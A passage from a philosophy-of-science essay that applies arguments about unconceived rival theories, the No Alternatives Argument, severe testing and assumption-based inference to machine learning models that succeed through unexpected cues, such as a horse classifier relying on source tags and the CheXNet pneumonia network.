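Other critics question the historical evidence. Sample reports P. D. Magnus's objection that physicists gave up Newton's theory partly because new findings conflicted with it, so Einstein's theory had not been an equally good choice all along. Juha Saatsi asks why it matters that one historical figure missed a theory if it was available to the scientific community. Samuel Ruhmkorff also stresses this difference between individuals and the community, and argues that Stanford has not shown that present theories are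 likely to have plausible unknown rivals. Peter Godfrey-Smith is more hopeful about what happens once a rival appears, because scientists may usually be able to find new evidence that decides between the theories they have, even if the evidence at any one time may leave several open.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts Stanford's point that scientists regularly miss serious rivals but thinks it changes little, because people who believe scientific theories already had to answer an older argument, that most past theories turned out to be false. He answers both arguments by believing only the parts of a theory that are likely to last, which he identifies by causal knowledge detailed enough to let people manipulate something systematically. For example, physicists have held very different theories of the electron, but all of them believed in negative charge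 and could manipulate things that had it. He therefore calls Stanford's argument "something of a novel red herring". Magnus (2009) disagrees in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, arguing that Stanford's version also explains why science falls short.

The machine learning cases give Chakravartty's criterion some support. Claims based on a score alone did badly, while findings from experiments that changed one thing have mostly held up. Nobody disputes that the horse classifier responded to the source tag. The criterion is harder to apply in the dispute about texture. Geirhos and colleagues also changed pictures systematically, and the answers they recorded still stand, but their description of the cue as texture is open to question.

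### How far the argument applies to machine learning

In one respect, the language-inference case fits Stanford's argument better than the change from Newton to Einstein does. Magnus's objection does not apply to the language-inference case, because the rival explanation needed no new findings. Anyone who had thought of that explanation could have tested it as soon as SNLI appeared.

Most of the rival explanations, however, were far less original than Galton's theory. A model may pick up a trace of where an example came from, use only part of its input, compare the parts superficially, or have seen the test items before. These four types cover the source tags, the premise-blind classifiers, the HANS rules and the memorised mathematics problems, so researchers can check for many rivals without much imagination. But a researcher who knows the general type may still miss the particular cue.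 Someone worried about traces of the source might have compared the cameras used for the horse photographs and never looked at the captions.

Testing is also unusually quick and easy. Researchers can copy a trained model, change one feature of its input and run it again within minutes, whereas biologists in Darwin's time had no such way to choose between theories of inheritance. This supports Godfrey-Smith's optimism, but only for rival explanations that someone has already thought of.

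In several cases, researchers overlooked a rival explanation that someone had already thought of, so these cases are not evidence that people lack imagination. Zech and colleagues published the explanation that applied to the COVID-19 detectors two years before anyone built them. Saatsi could say that the community already had the idea, but that did not help the groups that trained detectors without testing for it, or anyone who relied on their results.

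Sample suggests that people's roles give them obligations even when they can't always meet them. A doctor, for instance, ought to weigh all the possible treatments, even at the end of a shift that makes it hard to think clearly. Similarly, we expect scientists to consider serious alternatives even though nobody can think of them all. By this standard, it is reasonable to criticise a machine learning group for skipping a published check, but harsh to blame anyone for failing to imagine a caption in the corner of a horse photograph.

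The historical step of the argument is weaker in machine learning, since people know these cases because an explanation failed. Konstantinou also objects that Stanford relies on vague terms such as "likely" and "plausible" to say which rivals matter. He draws on Timothy Williamson's notion of a safe belief, one that a person could not easily have held falsely.

Retraining a model with different random seeds partly measures how easily a belief about it could have been false. Suppose a researcher trains one BERT, sees a good MultiNLI score and concludes that the model can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues trained a hundred copies that had nearly the same score but differed widely on sentences that swapped subject and object. Even if the researcher's belief were true of that one copy, it would not be safe, because a different seed could easily have made it false. Similar results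 across copies would not show that the belief is true, since the copies may all share the same shortcut.

### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raises another objection, which does not depend on history. Scientists choose the best explanation from those they happen to have, and it may be the best of a bad lot. To believe it, they also need a reason to think that the truth is probably among those explanations. "It learned to recognise horses" was a better explanation of the classifier's score than luck or memorisation, but all three left out the source tags.

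A hard search that turns up no alternatives might provide such a reason. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) defend this idea in *The No Alternatives Argument*. They had in mind fields such as string theory, where physicists cannot run the experiments that could test a theory and trust it partly because they have found nothing else that works. They show that, under certain conditions, failing to find an alternative after a long and hard search raises the probability that a theory agrees with all past and future observations.

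The theory does not predict F directly, so the proof goes through the number of alternatives that exist. In the simplest case, there are either none or many, with probabilities y₀ and y₁. Let t₀ and t₁ be the probability of T in each case, and f₀ and f₁ the probability that the search fails. Then

P(T and F) − P(T) P(F) = y₀ y₁ (t₀ − t₁)(f₀ − f₁)

The right side is positive if having no alternatives makes it more likely both that the theory is right and that the search fails, so learning F then raises the probability of T. The proof also assumes that a failed search is relevant to T only through the number of alternatives, and that this number is independent of the problem's difficulty. Neither y₀ nor y₁ can be zero, so someone already certain that many alternatives exist will learn nothing from a failed search.

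To see how much a failed search can add, suppose y₀ and y₁ are both 0.5, t₀ is 0.9 and t₁ is 0.3, so the prior probability of T is 0.6. If there are no alternatives, the search must fail. If there are many, it misses them 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. With easy and hard equally likely, f₁ is 0.55. A failed search then raises the probability of T from 0.60 to 0.69. It also raises the probability that the problem is hard from 0.50 to 0.61, a proportionally larger increase. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search may support the claim that the problem is too hard for present science more than it supports the theory.

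In most of the machine learning cases, no one had searched seriously for alternatives. People used the photograph collection for years without reporting the source tags, but hardly anyone had looked for such a cue, so f₁ was close to 1 and the lack of reports was almost no evidence against one. Even when people do search, if they miss existing alternatives 90% of the time, finding nothing raises the probability in the example only from 0.60 to 0.62.

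The starting probabilities are often less favourable too, because underspecification makes it hard to believe that only one rule fits. If y₀ is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the original search raises the probability of T only from 0.33 to 0.35. How many rules fit depends on what counts as a separate alternative, which Dawid and colleagues leave to the scientists in each field. For example, two networks that both recognise horses but differ in small ways might count as one alternative or two.

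Philosophers have also questioned the argument itself. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, points out its assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and proves a more general theorem. The assumption is doubtful for image classifiers, since a detailed photograph contains many possible cues and is harder to search. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence.

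Tushar Menon argued that a failed search for alternatives matters only if one chooses implausible prior probabilities. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that suitable priors are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues similarly suggest that if theories of a certain kind have repeatedly made correct predictions, there are probably few alternatives to the next one. Researchers who explain high test scores have no comparable record of correct predictions.

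The same ambiguity arises when many people try and fail to solve a problem. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge asked researchers to predict how 15-year-olds and their families were doing, using data from a long-running American survey. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that all 160 models did poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for being laid off.

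Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from these many failures only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor. The failures don't show that people's lives are inherently unpredictable, because the data were limited. They covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 features for each. When other researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families, they found relevant facts that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family.

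### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and would very probably have agreed with it less well if the claim were false.

One test can be severe for one claim and weak for another. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs. If its expected accuracy were only 85%, it would score this high less than once in 100,000 tests, so the claim that its accuracy is above 85% has passed a severe test. The same test is weak for the claim that the classifier recognises horses. If it instead follows a tag rule with an expected accuracy of 90%, it will still score at least 88% about 98% of the time, so the test would almost never have exposed the error.

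We could do that calculation only because we knew about the tag rule. "If the claim were false" covers every way it could be false, including ways nobody has listed, so severity seems to have the same problem as the Bayes calculation. Mayo's solution is to test small claims, each about a particular error. If the claim is that the classifier's answers do not depend on the corner of the picture, it is clear what would make it false, and researchers can test it by changing the corner. They can rule out errors one by one without comparing a whole theory with every possible competitor. But the claim that a classifier recognises horses is broad, and passing several such tests does not rule out every other error.

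A test can sometimes rule out a whole class of rival explanations without anyone listing them. In Niven and Kao's mirrored argument test, every rule that uses only the warrants scores 50%, whatever words it relies on. A model that scored 80% would therefore have passed a severe test of the claim that it uses more than the warrants, even if we did not know which cue words it might have used instead. We would still not know whether it followed the argument, because it might combine the warrants with the rest of the item in some superficial way.

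The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists always test a hypothesis together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same solution for Mercury, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained Mercury's motion.

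A network may fail on silhouettes because it has learned nothing about shape, or because black pictures are unlike its training images. Controlling for such possibilities helps make a challenge set a severe test.

### What else must be true

Freiesleben and Zezulka approach the problem through the assumptions that connect a score with a conclusion. They write M ∧ A → I, where M is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference that the two together support. A researcher who wants a stronger conclusion has to defend more assumptions. Their procedure has four steps, which we can apply to CheXNet, the pneumonia network:

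1. *Define the conclusion.* Rajpurkar and colleagues concluded that the network detects pneumonia on chest X-rays better than practising radiologists.
2. *State the conditions under which it would follow.* The table below lists these separately for each stage of the argument.
3. *Look for evidence for and against each condition.* This can include results from other studies and knowledge of medicine as well as test scores.
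4. *Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.* The researcher then checks the narrower conclusion in the same way.

| Stage of the argument | Conditions | Evidence about CheXNet |
|---|---|---|
| From the test X-rays to others from the same source | The test X-rays are independent of the network, come from the same source and are numerous enough | The X-rays were held out, but there were only 420, and the lead over the radiologists was barely significant |
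| From one source to other hospitals and measures | Performance is similar elsewhere, and other measures of it are informative | A reproduction trained at the NIH did worse at Mount Sinai |
| From test performance to diagnosing pneumonia | The task, patients and measure reflect real diagnosis | There was no independent diagnosis, and the radiologists did not have the patients' histories |
| From diagnosing pneumonia to use in a hospital | The planned use reflects benefits and harms, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects | The test measured none of these |

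The conclusion that still holds is about agreement between readers on X-rays from the NIH. The later stages are weaker for different reasons. For example, more X-rays from Mount Sinai would help with the second, but the third needs better diagnoses for comparison.

Conditions on how performance is measured can matter as much as conditions on the data. ImageNet's main competition counted a network as right if the official label was among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a network could therefore get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its other four guesses were a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan. Another network could get no credit for naming two other kinds of schnauzer and the mailbox and street sign that were also in the picture.

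This procedure does not identify the alternative explanations that researchers have missed. It requires a model to perform similarly under relevant changes, but researchers must decide which changes are relevant. A network that detects collapsed lungs by relying on chest drains might do equally well at every hospital they try. Writing the assumptions down still gives other people something specific to question. Radiologists might see nothing suspicious in a high AUC for collapsed lungs, but many would object to the assumption that nothing outside the lungs indicates the diagnosis.

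### Unexpected cues that are real signals

Some of the cues that models use without people's knowledge may be good ones, even when a model's errors make it seem to have learned something worthless. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In a famous case, a network called GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After researchers added noise too faint for people to see, it labelled the picture as a gibbon with even greater confidence.

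Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is often wrong. They proposed that networks are sensitive to features that small changes can destroy but that still help predict the right label for new pictures. In one experiment, they altered pictures just enough for a network to assign them to another class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels would have looked wrong to a person. The new network still did much better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels, so the features that people could not see did help to identify ordinary objects.

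Clever Hans gave right answers by using a poor cue. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) considers an "actually smart Hans", a network that would succeed by finding features that hold across large, complicated datasets and are useful for prediction, but that people cannot recognise and have no concept for. Cameron Buckner had already called such features "human-inscrutable" in 2020. The network's high score would be a good guide to its future performance, but scientists would not understand why it succeeded.

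Boge takes much of his evidence from particle physics. Chang and colleagues trained a network to recognise simulated collisions that had produced a new particle. Physicists usually detect such a particle by a bump in the distribution of a mass that they calculate from the collision's products. To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers gave each collision a weight that cancelled out the bump. In one simulation, the network's performance then fell to guessing. In another, it fell that far only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles scattered.

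This was a fairly severe test, because a network that relied on anything unrelated to these quantities should have kept some of its accuracy. But the weighting also slightly changed the distributions of other quantities, so it did not isolate the mass perfectly.

Iten and colleagues built a network called SciNet, which had to summarise a pendulum's past positions in three internal numbers before predicting its future position. Although SciNet was given neither constant, one number matched the damping constant in the physicists' equation and another matched the spring constant. The third hardly changed, since two were enough.

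In both examples, researchers already knew the quantities they were looking for. They could plot SciNet's internal numbers against the damping constant because physicists had the concept of damping. Nobody could make such a plot for a quantity that no scientist has thought of yet. Boge considers it likely that networks will find such quantities, but these examples show only that they can find known ones. Networks can also predict race from chest X-rays, and nobody has yet explained how. That case is closer to finding an unknown quantity, though the cue could turn out to be something familiar.

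Whether a cue is a shortcut also depends on which changes to the input matter for the model's intended use. The features that Ilyas and colleagues studied work on ordinary pictures but fail when someone tampers with the pictures. They could be good for sorting holiday photographs and dangerous in a security system. So a model that ignores the cue people expected it to use may still be reliable, and finding that it ignores the cue refutes only their explanation of how it works.

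### Using a model without believing the explanation

Van Fraassen holds that science aims for theories that are right about everything observable, and that scientists can make full use of a theory without believing the rest of it. His example is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. A physicist can use the theory without deciding which is true.

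Rival explanations of a machine learning model's success usually differ in what they predict about its observable behaviour. For example, a network that detects pneumonia from the lungs and one that works by identifying the scanner may give the same results until the hospital buys a new scanner. If the hospital then keeps relying on the network because it was accurate before, it is assuming an explanation of how the network works, whether or not anyone has stated one.

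According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics raise a similar difficulty for van Fraassen, since past evidence doesn't guarantee that a theory will be right about future observations either. He accepts that risk because people can't use a theory without taking it, but he sees no reason to take a bigger one. Someone who took the same position on a classifier would believe only that it will stay as accurate on the same kind of data. That belief is enough for sorting more photographs from the 2007 collection's source, where the classifier's reliance on the tags might do no harm.

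Freiesleben and Zezulka also separate interpreting a score from deciding whether to use a model. The interpretation can be correct even when the model should not be used. The asthma rule, for example, was accurate under the usual care but would have been a dangerous guide to treatment.

How much evidence to demand also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of policies based on predictions about people's lives. If a government wrongly believes such predictions are nearly useless, it may miss chances to help people more effectively. It may waste public money and harm the people it meant to help if it wrongly believes the predictions are accurate.
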